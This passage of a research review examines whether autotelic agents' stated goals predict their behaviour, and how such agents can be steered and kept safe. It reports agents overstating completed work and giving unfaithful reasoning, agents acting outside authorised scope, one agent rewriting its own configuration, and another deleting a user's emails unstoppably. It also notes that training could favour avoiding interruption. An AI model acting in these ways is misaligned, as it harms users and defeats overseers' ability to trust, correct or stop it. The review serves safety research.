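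Changing the model while keeping the prompt fixed made a large difference. In the public-service scenarios, the share of open-ended runs that produced something ranged from 0% for Gemma 3 12B to 90% for Apertus 8B, although more than half of Apertus's runs produced only boilerplate. On the island, agents based on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 had the full persona but took up far fewer activities than those based on Opus 4.7. The prompt therefore can't fully explain what the agents do, but these differences don't show whether they act from habit or preference, since both would vary from model to model.

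An agent in an unfamiliar world may still choose its goals out of habit. The island was new, but bowling, constellations and spelling out one's name are all common in text. Habit could also explain the calculators and palindrome checkers. It is the best-supported explanation for these agents' choices, but a stronger test, which none of these studies ran, would train otherwise identical models on different text and compare the goals they set.

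The agents' behavior also provides little evidence of preference, because they gave up nothing to pursue their goals. An agent that redoes its juggling record does extra work, but it has nothing else to do with the time. Researchers could make an agent choose between finishing a drawing and something else it tends to pursue, then increase how much of the other activity it must give up to draw. The agent that drew for 25 hours read a list of its earlier drawings at the start of each session, so it may only have been continuing the list. Researchers could test this by deleting every mention of drawing from its memory. If it took up drawing again, a lasting tendency in the model would be the more likely explanation, and the choice test could then show whether that tendency amounts to a preference.

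## Whether a stated goal tells an observer what the agent will do

Goals written as sentences are easy to inspect. A person can read them, count those that involve food, or search them for the word "knife", which isn't possible with latent vectors. *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes chain of thought, the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers, as in a sense "pre-interpreted" because it is already in natural language. The paper adds that this text is often an inaccurate account of what happens inside the model. A goal sentence could also be easy to read but misleading.

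### Four links between the sentence and the behaviour

Suppose a household robot sets itself the goal "put the toys away". Its owner reads this and expects to find the toys in their box and the rest of the room undisturbed. That expectation is sound only if four things are true:

1. The sentence means the same to the robot as it does to the owner.
2. The goal-achievement function tests for that meaning.
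3. The policy pursues the goal.
4. The sentence covers what matters about how the robot does it.

The robot may have learned the word *away* from scenes in which toys ended up in a box with a lid. In those scenes the toys were both out of sight and where they belonged, so the robot might take *away* to mean "out of sight" and push the toys under the sofa. Checking the training examples wouldn't reveal the problem, because both meanings fit every one.

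A word's meaning can also drift during training. Suppose the robot's judge learns partly from its own verdicts and accepts a toy lying behind the box as put *away*. Training on that verdict makes it slightly more likely to accept other toys near the box. Eventually *away* might cover anything that isn't on the carpet, even though the wording of the goals hasn't changed. IMAGINE avoids this loop because its judge learns only from the partner's descriptions. A language model with fixed weights can't drift through training, but a note in its memory such as "the room is tidy once the floor is clear" could similarly change what it counts as tidy.

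A network probably has to change how it represents goals in order to learn, since Gaven and colleagues got poor results when they froze MAGELLAN's language model. But its representation of a sentence can change without changing which situations satisfy that sentence, so only a test on actual situations can detect drift.

The goal-achievement function can be wrong even if the component that wrote the goal interpreted it correctly. For the goal "put the toys away", a language model may write a test that checks only that no toy is touching the floor. A robot trained on that test then learns to pile the toys on the sofa. ELLM rewarded senseless goals disproportionately often, so even an accurate list of the suggested goals was a poor guide to what the agent practised.

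Even if the test is sound, the policy may not achieve the goal. The robot might be unable to grip soft toys and leave them on the carpet. Or it might have fetched the remote control so often that it now picks one up whenever it sees one. The owner would want to know which had happened, because the first is a lack of skill and the second looks more like a competing goal.

Finally, the robot could put every toy in the box and knock over a vase on the way. The sentence doesn't mention vases, so the goal-achievement function returns 1. The owner assumed the robot would be careful, but the goal didn't require it.

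### Why wider exploration strains the links

All four links probably weaken as an agent explores more widely, because its new goals are less like the situations in which it learned its words. This is an argument, not an experimental result. "Put the garden away for the winter" uses familiar words, but an agent that learned them from scenes with toys and boxes would have little basis for judging what counts as success.

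Longer goals contain more conditions to check. A judge that is right about each condition 95% of the time, with independent errors, is right about all five conditions of a longer goal only 77% of the time. Abstract goals such as "make the room welcoming" may have no agreed conditions. The policy has had the least practice on new goals, and it has more previously learned behaviors to fall back on. More skills also give the agent more ways to cause damage that the stated goal doesn't mention. For example, a robot that has learned to turn on taps might flood the kitchen.

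The archive of goals soon becomes too long to read. Reading LMA3's roughly 9,000 goals at ten seconds each would take 25 hours, not counting time spent watching the agent's attempts. Searching is quicker, but a search for "knife" misses "cut the string". A language model could summarise the list, though the reader would then also have to trust the summary.

### A known goal in a grid

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how an agent's goal relates to its policy, using an unambiguous goal. GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, had to reach a marked square in a grid of walls and open cells. It received the whole grid as text and chose one step at a time, and the researchers compared each step with the shortest route.

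The model took an optimal step 97% of the time on the smallest grids (7 by 7) and 79% of the time on the largest (15 by 15). It always took an optimal step in grids without walls, but did so only 67% of the time in full mazes. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. The stated goal therefore predicted the model's behaviour well when the task was easy and less well when it was hard.

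The researchers then added a key. When the key opened a door on the route, the model fetched it and reached the goal in every run. After they removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked it up in 17% of runs. Of its few wrong steps, 75% went towards the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, the model collected a useless key on one of them in 67% of runs. It reached the goal in 71.4% of runs, compared with 75.5% without the key, a difference that could be chance. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model associates keys with progress in games. Someone who knew only the stated goal would have had no reason to expect the detours.

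An agent can take a wrong step because it has a competing goal or because it represents the grid inaccurately. To distinguish the two, the researchers trained small networks (probes) to reconstruct the grid from the model's internal activity. The better type of probe identified about 70% of cells. It placed the agent and the target within two cells of their true positions on average, but it recovered the walls poorly. About 58% of the model's wrong steps would have been optimal on the reconstructed grid, which suggests that many errors came from an inaccurate representation of the grid. Some of these matches must be coincidence, since one or two of the four possible steps are usually optimal on any grid.

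A different probe predicted the model's next moves. It got the next step right 42% of the time before the model reasoned and 66% of the time afterward. At best, it got five steps in a row right 7% of the time, compared with 0.1% for guessing. The internal activity thus contained a plan, but one too rough for an observer to forecast the route. Altering this activity changed the model's choices only when the researchers edited all the layers at once, so it remains unclear how much the model uses the information the probes found.

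### Asking an agent for its goal after a long run

The goal never changed in the grid, but Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether agents could return to a goal after pursuing a different one. They put four language models from 2024 in charge of a simulated investment fund. The lasting goal was to minimise the emissions of the companies in the portfolio, but the agents first had to maximise profits for a while. They then had to sell the polluting shares while under pressure from emails and news articles to keep pursuing profit. At the end, the researchers asked each agent to state its goal.

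Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept to the lasting goal almost perfectly and never stated a conflicting one. GPT-4o mini drifted badly and stated a conflicting goal in a large majority of runs. Across the models, stated goals and trading behaviour were closely correlated, so an observer could learn something about an agent's trading by asking for its goal. The original instruction was the same in every run, so rereading it would not have helped. This suggests that a goal stored in an archive should carry less weight than one the agent has just restated.

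The correlation compares models and conditions, however, and doesn't show that the statement was accurate in each run. The agents could also see their own past trades and may have inferred their goals from those trades, as an outside observer could. *Empty Commitments* (2026) cites other studies that found agents breaking instructions they had agreed to, overstating how much work they had completed, or writing reports that didn't match their action logs.

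### Whether written reasoning fills the gaps

Language-model agents often write down their reasoning, which could reveal what a short goal sentence leaves out. Researchers commonly test whether such reasoning is faithful by planting a hint in a question and, if the hint changes the answer, checking whether the reasoning mentions it. According to earlier work cited in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning mention such hints less than 20% of the time. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that in an experiment with 445 logic puzzles, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) found unfaithful reasoning even in response to ordinary questions without planted hints, although models trained to reason at length generally did better.

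*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. This is plausible, since any short account of a decision leaves something out. But the omission matters to an observer if the same influence would change the agent's next decision.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, followed up the grid study by interrupting GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning and forcing it to choose a step. The model's preferred step typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning. The researchers could identify where the text committed to a step in 753 decisions. In all but one of these, the preference had settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens (words or parts of words), so an observer reading along would have learned of the decision late.

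The text still influenced the model's choice. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the second-favourite step was correct, the model always switched to that step if the probability of its original choice had been below 70%. When that probability was above 95%, it still switched in 62.5% of cases. But in three examples, the model chose to move in a direction even though, when asked separately, it correctly reported that a wall blocked the way. A tidying robot could similarly report that a vase is in its path and still drive into it.

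Newer models won't necessarily be easier to monitor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, released in September, reports that the model is less monitorable than GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning that overseers are less able to detect problems from its reasoning.

### How to measure legibility over a long run

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that when a model only converses, there is no clear distinction between what it says and what it does. This makes its claims hard to check. A robot is easier to check because an observer can see whether the toys are in the box. Researchers could therefore test whether the goal sentence helps people predict what the robot will do.

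Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, ran a test like this on models' explanations of their answers. A model decides, for example, whether a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model then predicts the first one's answer about a similar patient, once without the explanation and once with it. If the accuracy is A₀ without it and A₁ with it, the gain is

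(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀),

which is the net share of errors that the explanation removes. A rise from 70% to 79% gives 0.3.

Across 18 models, explanations removed between 11% and 37% of prediction errors. They helped most with predictions about diabetes (43% on average) and least with moral dilemmas (6%). A model's own explanation helped slightly more than one written by a different model that had given the same answer. But between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning all five predictor models got the answer wrong. In one case, GPT-5.2 let a car drive into four men instead of swerving into four women, citing a principle of not taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the men and women.

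People may benefit less from stated goals. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), 28 participants predicted GPT-4's answers to yes-or-no questions. Explanations raised their accuracy only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. If goal sentences have the same effect, they could make an owner trust the robot more without making its behaviour much easier to predict.

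Both studies used answers to questions rather than an agent's actions over a long run. To adapt the test to the tidying robot, researchers could show observers a room and ask which objects the robot will move, where each will end up, and what it might damage. Some observers would see the real goal sentence, some would see no sentence, and some would see a sentence from another attempt in a similar room. Repeating this every few thousand episodes, with old and new goals, would show whether the sentences become less useful as exploration widens. Observers should also rate their confidence, so that researchers can detect false reassurance.

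Researchers couldn't tell from a drop in accuracy which link had failed, so each link needs its own test. To detect drift in meaning, they could keep a fixed set of photographs that people have labelled with goals, and run every saved version of the judge on it. They could also have people recheck a sample of accepted attempts. To test the policy, they could leave a tempting but irrelevant object in the room. To find side effects, they could record everything that changed and compare it with what readers of the goal sentence expected. Arghal and colleagues have already tested the policy with a useless key, and Faldor and colleagues had people check OMNI-EPIC's success tests. Neither study tracked how the results changed as an agent's goals became more varied.

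Researchers can check a large archive of goals by sampling it. If a random sample of 300 goals contains no misleading ones, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of the goals in the archive are misleading. In an archive of 9,000, that could still leave almost 90 misleading goals, and the sample could easily miss a single dangerous one, such as a goal that involves the gas hob.

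## Steering and safety when the agent chooses its own goals

A person who reads an agent's goals and objects to one needs a way to change what the agent does next. With an ordinary agent, an engineer can rewrite the task or the reward. An autotelic agent writes its own tasks, and one reason to build it is that it may come up with tasks nobody else would.

### Control against creativity

Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020), in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*, argue that it is hard to set bounds in advance on a process that people value for its surprises. They discuss open-ended search in general, including simulated evolution, and distinguish three things that can differ. The *ideal objective* is what the designer hopes for, including that nobody gets hurt. The *explicit incentives* are what the algorithm rewards. The *agent incentives* are what the resulting agents pursue.

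Developers who want an accurate classifier can reward accuracy directly, but if they want a helpful household robot and reward it for learning progress in a simulated home, they are only guessing that this will make it helpful. The robot could also develop a tendency of its own, such as opening every cupboard it passes, because cupboards used to contain new things to practise on.

Ecoffet and colleagues' main example is biological evolution. It favoured survival and reproduction, but people have appetites that can now make them ill, and they use birth control. The paper argues that nearly everything of moral worth in human life, such as justice and love, also came from departing from evolution's incentive, so tying agents more tightly to an explicit incentive won't necessarily make them better. This is weak reassurance, however, because the people who judge that evolution turned out well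 are its products.

Control is also difficult because the designer acts indirectly, more like the regulator of an economy than the designer of a product. The evidence from nature is mixed. Breeders produced tame foxes within 30 generations, which suggests that people can reshape what an open-ended process has made. But the cane toads released in Australia caused ecological havoc and didn't solve the problem they were meant to address. Ecoffet and colleagues mostly propose research and offer few confident recommendations.

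An agent's goals can be surprising and still be bounded in some ways. A parent may not know which games a child will invent in the garden but still be confident that they will all take place inside the fence. How safe this is depends largely on whether anything inside the fence is dangerous.

### No fixed objective to align

*Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* (Sheth, Wehner and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) argues that open-ended systems pose problems that existing safety methods weren't built for. Alignment methods usually compare an agent's behaviour with an objective its designer chose. A robot that practises stacking boxes today and emptying cupboards tomorrow has no single objective for this comparison, so the designer can only influence the process that produces its goals.

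This argument fits autotelic agents better than open-ended systems in general, because the lack of a fixed objective comes from letting the agent choose its goals, not from open-endedness itself. Sheth and colleagues adopt Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness, which requires novelty and learnability but not changing goals. Hughes and colleagues' first example is AlphaGo, which kept finding new strategies although its objective of winning at Go never changed.

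The position paper also argues that an agent's values can shift as it evolves, so a safety test may soon be out of date. Let R_t(A) be the harm an observer expects from a future product A, given what the observer knows at time t, and let ε be the highest acceptable level. Certification fails if

R_t(A_t′) ≤ ε but R_t(A_t\*) > ε, with t < t′ < t\*.

A tester who approves everything a robot is likely to do next month has not approved what it will do next year. One test therefore isn't enough, but later goals won't necessarily be worse. An agent that kept writing new poems forever could be open-ended without becoming dangerous. Sheth and colleagues accept that alignment failures don't follow from novelty and learnability alone.

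One report cited as evidence of drift describes an agent built on OpenClaw, a system for running autonomous agents. The agent had scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and people noticed the change in its behaviour only two weeks later. This is one reported incident, so it shows that drift can happen but not how often.

Sheth and colleagues' third argument is that components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. Suppose a household robot's proposer suggests only harmless goals, its judge is accurate, and its library stores only skills that worked. The robot warms a towel by draping it over a radiator, and the library stores "drape cloth over something warm". Later the proposer suggests drying a tea towel, and the robot drapes it over the gas hob. Each component worked as intended, but together they created a fire risk. They make the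 argument mainly about groups of agents, where harmful behaviour can emerge even when each agent's incentives are benign. They present this as a possibility and don't measure how often it happens.

It is too strong to claim that speed, novelty and safety form an "impossible triangle", in which improving any two necessarily degrades the third. An agent that wastes half its time on duplicate goals could become faster and more inventive without becoming less safe. The example offered for this claim is a security audit that found 512 vulnerabilities in OpenClaw's public registry of skills, which had grown to more than 5,400 skills within 60 days. This suggests that the registry grew faster than its safeguards, not that the trade-off is unavoidable.

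The paper is also inconsistent about which development should wait. It says people must address the risks "before further development", but in reply to critics it denies that development should be broadly constrained, and it accepts weaker guarantees in low-stakes areas such as games. The milder position is easier to defend, since an agent exploring the game Crafter is very unlikely to hurt anyone.

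### Why some researchers want open-ended systems

Hughes and colleagues argue that open-endedness is essential for artificial superhuman intelligence, meaning a system that performs a wide range of tasks better than any person can. Such a system would have to discover things that nobody has written down. It is unlikely to learn how to do this from a fixed dataset, because people seldom record clearly how ideas develop or inventions come about. The system would therefore have to create its own data by proposing ideas and testing them against evidence, as scientists do. Hughes and colleagues also think people will need such discoveries to manage the risks of superhuman systems.

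They claim that nobody is likely to collect a sufficient dataset efficiently in advance, not that such a dataset is impossible. Even if they are right, this gives only people who already want superhuman intelligence a reason to build open-ended systems. It also doesn't show that an open-ended system must choose its own goals, since AlphaGo counts as open-ended and doesn't choose its own.

Hughes and colleagues regard solutions to the safety problems as "minimum specifications" for any open-ended system worth building. In their view, safety and usefulness largely coincide. When people don't understand what a system produces, they can't guide it. The system is also no longer learnable for them, so by definition it is no longer open-ended.

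But learnability is weaker than understanding, because an observer could get better at predicting a robot's next goal without knowing what damage the robot might do in pursuing it. The definition also doesn't ensure oversight. If observers could no longer learn to predict a system, it would stop counting as "open-ended" but would keep running.

According to Hughes and colleagues, how to steer a system effectively while keeping it open-ended is an unsolved problem. They add that the system should alert people to unexpected and important results. Since some failures may be impossible to predict, they recommend building systems that adapt to failures and become safer as a result. This could work when the damage is minor, such as a broken vase, but not when it is irreversible.

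The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest. Hughes and colleagues want safety research done alongside work on open-endedness, while Sheth and colleagues want it done before deployment. A laboratory could do both by studying open-ended agents in simulation and keeping them out of people's homes until it can control them.

### Teaching an agent that still chooses for itself

Sigaud and colleagues argue that an agent can direct itself and still be teachable, because a teacher can influence how it represents its goals or which ones it picks. Their best evidence comes from Help Me Explore, a method for teaching GANGSTR. This agent arranges five simulated blocks. The tutor first suggests an arrangement at the edge of what the agent has discovered, then one a single block move beyond it. The agent remembers both and can practise them by itself. When the researchers varied the share of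 episodes with tutor-set goals from 0% to 100%, a moderate share worked best.

This is good evidence that teaching can help an agent that also sets its own goals. But the experiment measured learning, not whether the tutor could prevent the agent from building something. The tutor also had a complete map of the possible arrangements, and nobody has such a map for a kitchen. GANGSTR always pursued the tutor's suggestion at once, but Sigaud and colleagues note that a more realistic agent would need a way to choose between its own goals and the tutor's.

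A partner can influence an agent more gently by describing what it has done. The outcomes the partner mentions or ignores affect which goals the agent learns to represent. But the agent can still pursue outcomes the partner leaves out. IMAGINE's agents learned to grow plants even though their partner never described a plant growing.

### Changing what the agent finds interesting

In a system like OMNI, people can change what agents practise by editing the prompt that defines an interesting task. In OMNI's synonym experiment, adding one explanation to the prompt changed which tasks the agents practised and how many they learned. The researchers were trying to improve learning and did not test whether a prompt could keep agents away from harmful tasks.

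OMNI's task weighting would also need to change, because it makes boring tasks rare without excluding them. An agent can occasionally repeat a harmless task such as collecting wood, but it should never select a dangerous one such as turning on the gas. Setting a dangerous task's weight to zero would prevent this, provided the model recognised the danger every time.

Zhang and colleagues expect failures when a system optimises for a model's approval. They propose regular human feedback as a remedy but did not test it. The same failures could affect a model that judges safety, because a task generator might learn which wordings the model approves.

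### Why filtering goals does not constrain methods

Real robots have already used goal filters. *AutoRT* (Ahn, Dwibedi and colleagues, 2024) describes a fleet of robots that worked in four office buildings for seven months. A language model read a description of what each robot's camera saw and proposed tasks. Its prompt contained a "robot constitution" with general rules based on Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, safety rules against handling things such as sharp objects, and limits due to the robot's single arm. A language model given a second prompt then assigned each task to a suitable control method or rejected it with a reason. People could also add a line of guidance, and Ahn and colleagues report that their approach can align the robots with human preferences.

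The wording of the rules matters. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) found that automatically amending one generated constitution raised its alignment rate on a benchmark from 68.7% to 80.6%, which still left almost a fifth of the cases wrong.

Even a perfect filter would have a more basic limitation, because it checks the wording of a goal and not how the agent achieves it. Suppose an agent looks after a research group's computers and sets itself the goal "get more storage space". The filter approves the goal because the sentence contains nothing objectionable. The goal-achievement function returns 1 once 100 gigabytes are free. The agent can reach that point in three ways, and it receives its reward at the last step. The number of steps in each is invented, and the discount factor γ is 0.95.

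| Method | Steps | Discounted reward | Side effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the group's backups | 1 | 1.00 | The group can't recover lost work |
| Buy storage from the group's account | 5 | 0.81 | The group pays for something it didn't approve |
| Find and remove duplicate files | 20 | 0.38 | None |

All three methods achieve the goal, so training favours the quickest, which is also the most harmful. The filter can't distinguish between them because it evaluates only the sentence g, while the harm depends on the agent's sequence of actions. It could prevent the deletion only by rejecting the goal altogether, which would also stop the agent from removing duplicates.

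Adding a condition to the goal helps if someone can check it. "Get more storage space without deleting backups" rules out the first method but not the second. "Without doing anything the group would object to" rules out both, but the judge has to know what the group would object to. Filtering subgoals would also help, because "delete the backups" looks much worse than the original goal. But the agent may carry out a step without first writing it down as a subgoal.

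Another approach, which Hughes and colleagues suggest, is to borrow methods from reinforcement learning that penalise unnecessary side effects on the environment. These could steer the agent away from deleting backups, but they may conflict with exploration, since an agent often explores by making changes it has never made before.

In AutoRT, robots often did something other than complete the task that the filter had approved. Only about 23% of roughly 77,000 attempts across its three control methods succeeded. Most of the failures were probably harmless, such as a missed grasp, but the filter had not assessed what the robots did in those attempts.

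In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents in their tests had acted outside their authorised scope. People had assigned these agents their tasks, so the incidents are evidence about the methods agents use, not the goals they choose for themselves.

### Limiting actions, reviewing goals and stopping the agent

Limits on what an agent can do apply whatever its goal is. The storage agent can't delete backups without permission, however it words its goal. Ahn and colleagues combined their written rules with conventional robot controls because even a good prompt doesn't guarantee that a language model will be safe. But permissions can be too broad or too narrow. The storage agent might overload another group's disk using only permitted actions, and it couldn't remove a corrupted backup even if someone wanted it to.

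Sheth and colleagues suggest restricting exploration to behaviour similar to something known to be safe. This requires a good measure of similarity, because the commands for deleting a temporary folder and deleting the only copy of someone's thesis may differ by a single word. Ecoffet and colleagues propose a simple benchmark for restricted exploration, in which a system must find as many new behaviours as possible without ever trying one that crashes into a wall. Recognising such a behaviour before trying it is difficult. Researchers have studied safe exploration in ordinary reinforcement learning, but these two papers only propose applying it to open-ended systems.

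Reviewing the archive of goals can reveal a worrying trend that no single goal would show. This may be practical for real robots, because they work slowly. AutoRT produced over 6,650 distinct instructions in seven months, or about 30 a day, which a person could read in a few minutes. Simulated agents can produce goals much faster. For them, Sheth and colleagues suggest a "complexity budget" that limits how much each output may differ from the last, so that reviewers can keep up. They haven't tested it, and by design it would give up some of the novelty that people want from these systems.

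When a reviewer deletes a goal, the agent doesn't necessarily lose the skill. If its skills are stored in network weights, it may still be able to do what the goal described, and its goal generator may produce the same goal again in other words. Deletion works better when the skill depends on written notes, as the island agents' skills did, though that experiment didn't test safety.

Stopping an agent ends its current attempt, whatever the goal or method, but somebody has to notice the problem in time. In AutoRT, one person supervised three to five mobile robots, or up to eight stationary ones. Software agents can act faster and out of sight. Sheth and colleagues cite a report that an OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after it lost an earlier instruction to ask first, and that the user couldn't stop it remotely.

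An agent that is stopped and then restarted with the same weights and archive may choose the same goal again, so the operator also needs an earlier copy of the agent to restore. An agent that earns reward only by finishing its goals loses that reward when someone interrupts it, so training could favour ways of avoiding interruption. Ecoffet and colleagues list several problems of understanding and controlling an agent, including whether it is indifferent to being switched off. They suggest human intervention as a research direction, not as a proven safeguard.

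### What experiments have measured

Few experiments appear to have measured safety or steerability in agents that choose their own goals. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) found no benchmark that tracked whether unsafe behaviour emerges through self-directed learning, or whether risks build up as an agent evolves. Self-evolving agents change themselves as they gain experience, for example by adding to their memory or rewriting their tools, but they don't necessarily choose their own tasks. Two studies from 2026 have since measured how these changes affect safety.

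*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) tested agents in a simulated household after every 20 steps of self-evolution. Safety fell sharply at the start and did not return to its original level with any model. It continued to decline in runs of more than 800 steps. All the experiences in the agents' memories came from harmless tasks, so a filter that checked only for harmful tasks would have approved them all and would not have prevented the decline.

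*SEABench* (2026) compared self-evolving agents with unevolved ones over 3,435 attempts each. The evolved agents had safety failures in 1,105 attempts (32%), and the unevolved agents in 833 (24%). The evolved agents also completed more of the test tasks, 47.2% compared with 35.7%. Both rates were about a third higher for the evolved agents. Some of the extra failures may have occurred because more capable agents get further into a task and have more chances to do something unsafe, but these totals aren't enough to tell.

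Both studies measured what happens when agents build on their own experience, but neither isolates the effect of letting an agent choose its goals. To isolate it, researchers could train two groups of agents that differ only in who picks the tasks. They could test a safeguard similarly, using Ecoffet and colleagues' proposal to copy a system partway through a run and let the copies continue with different random seeds. Only some copies would have the safeguard, and the rest would show how much harm varies by chance. The researchers would also need to count the skills each copy learned, because a filter that rejected every goal would prevent harm but leave the agent with nothing to practise.
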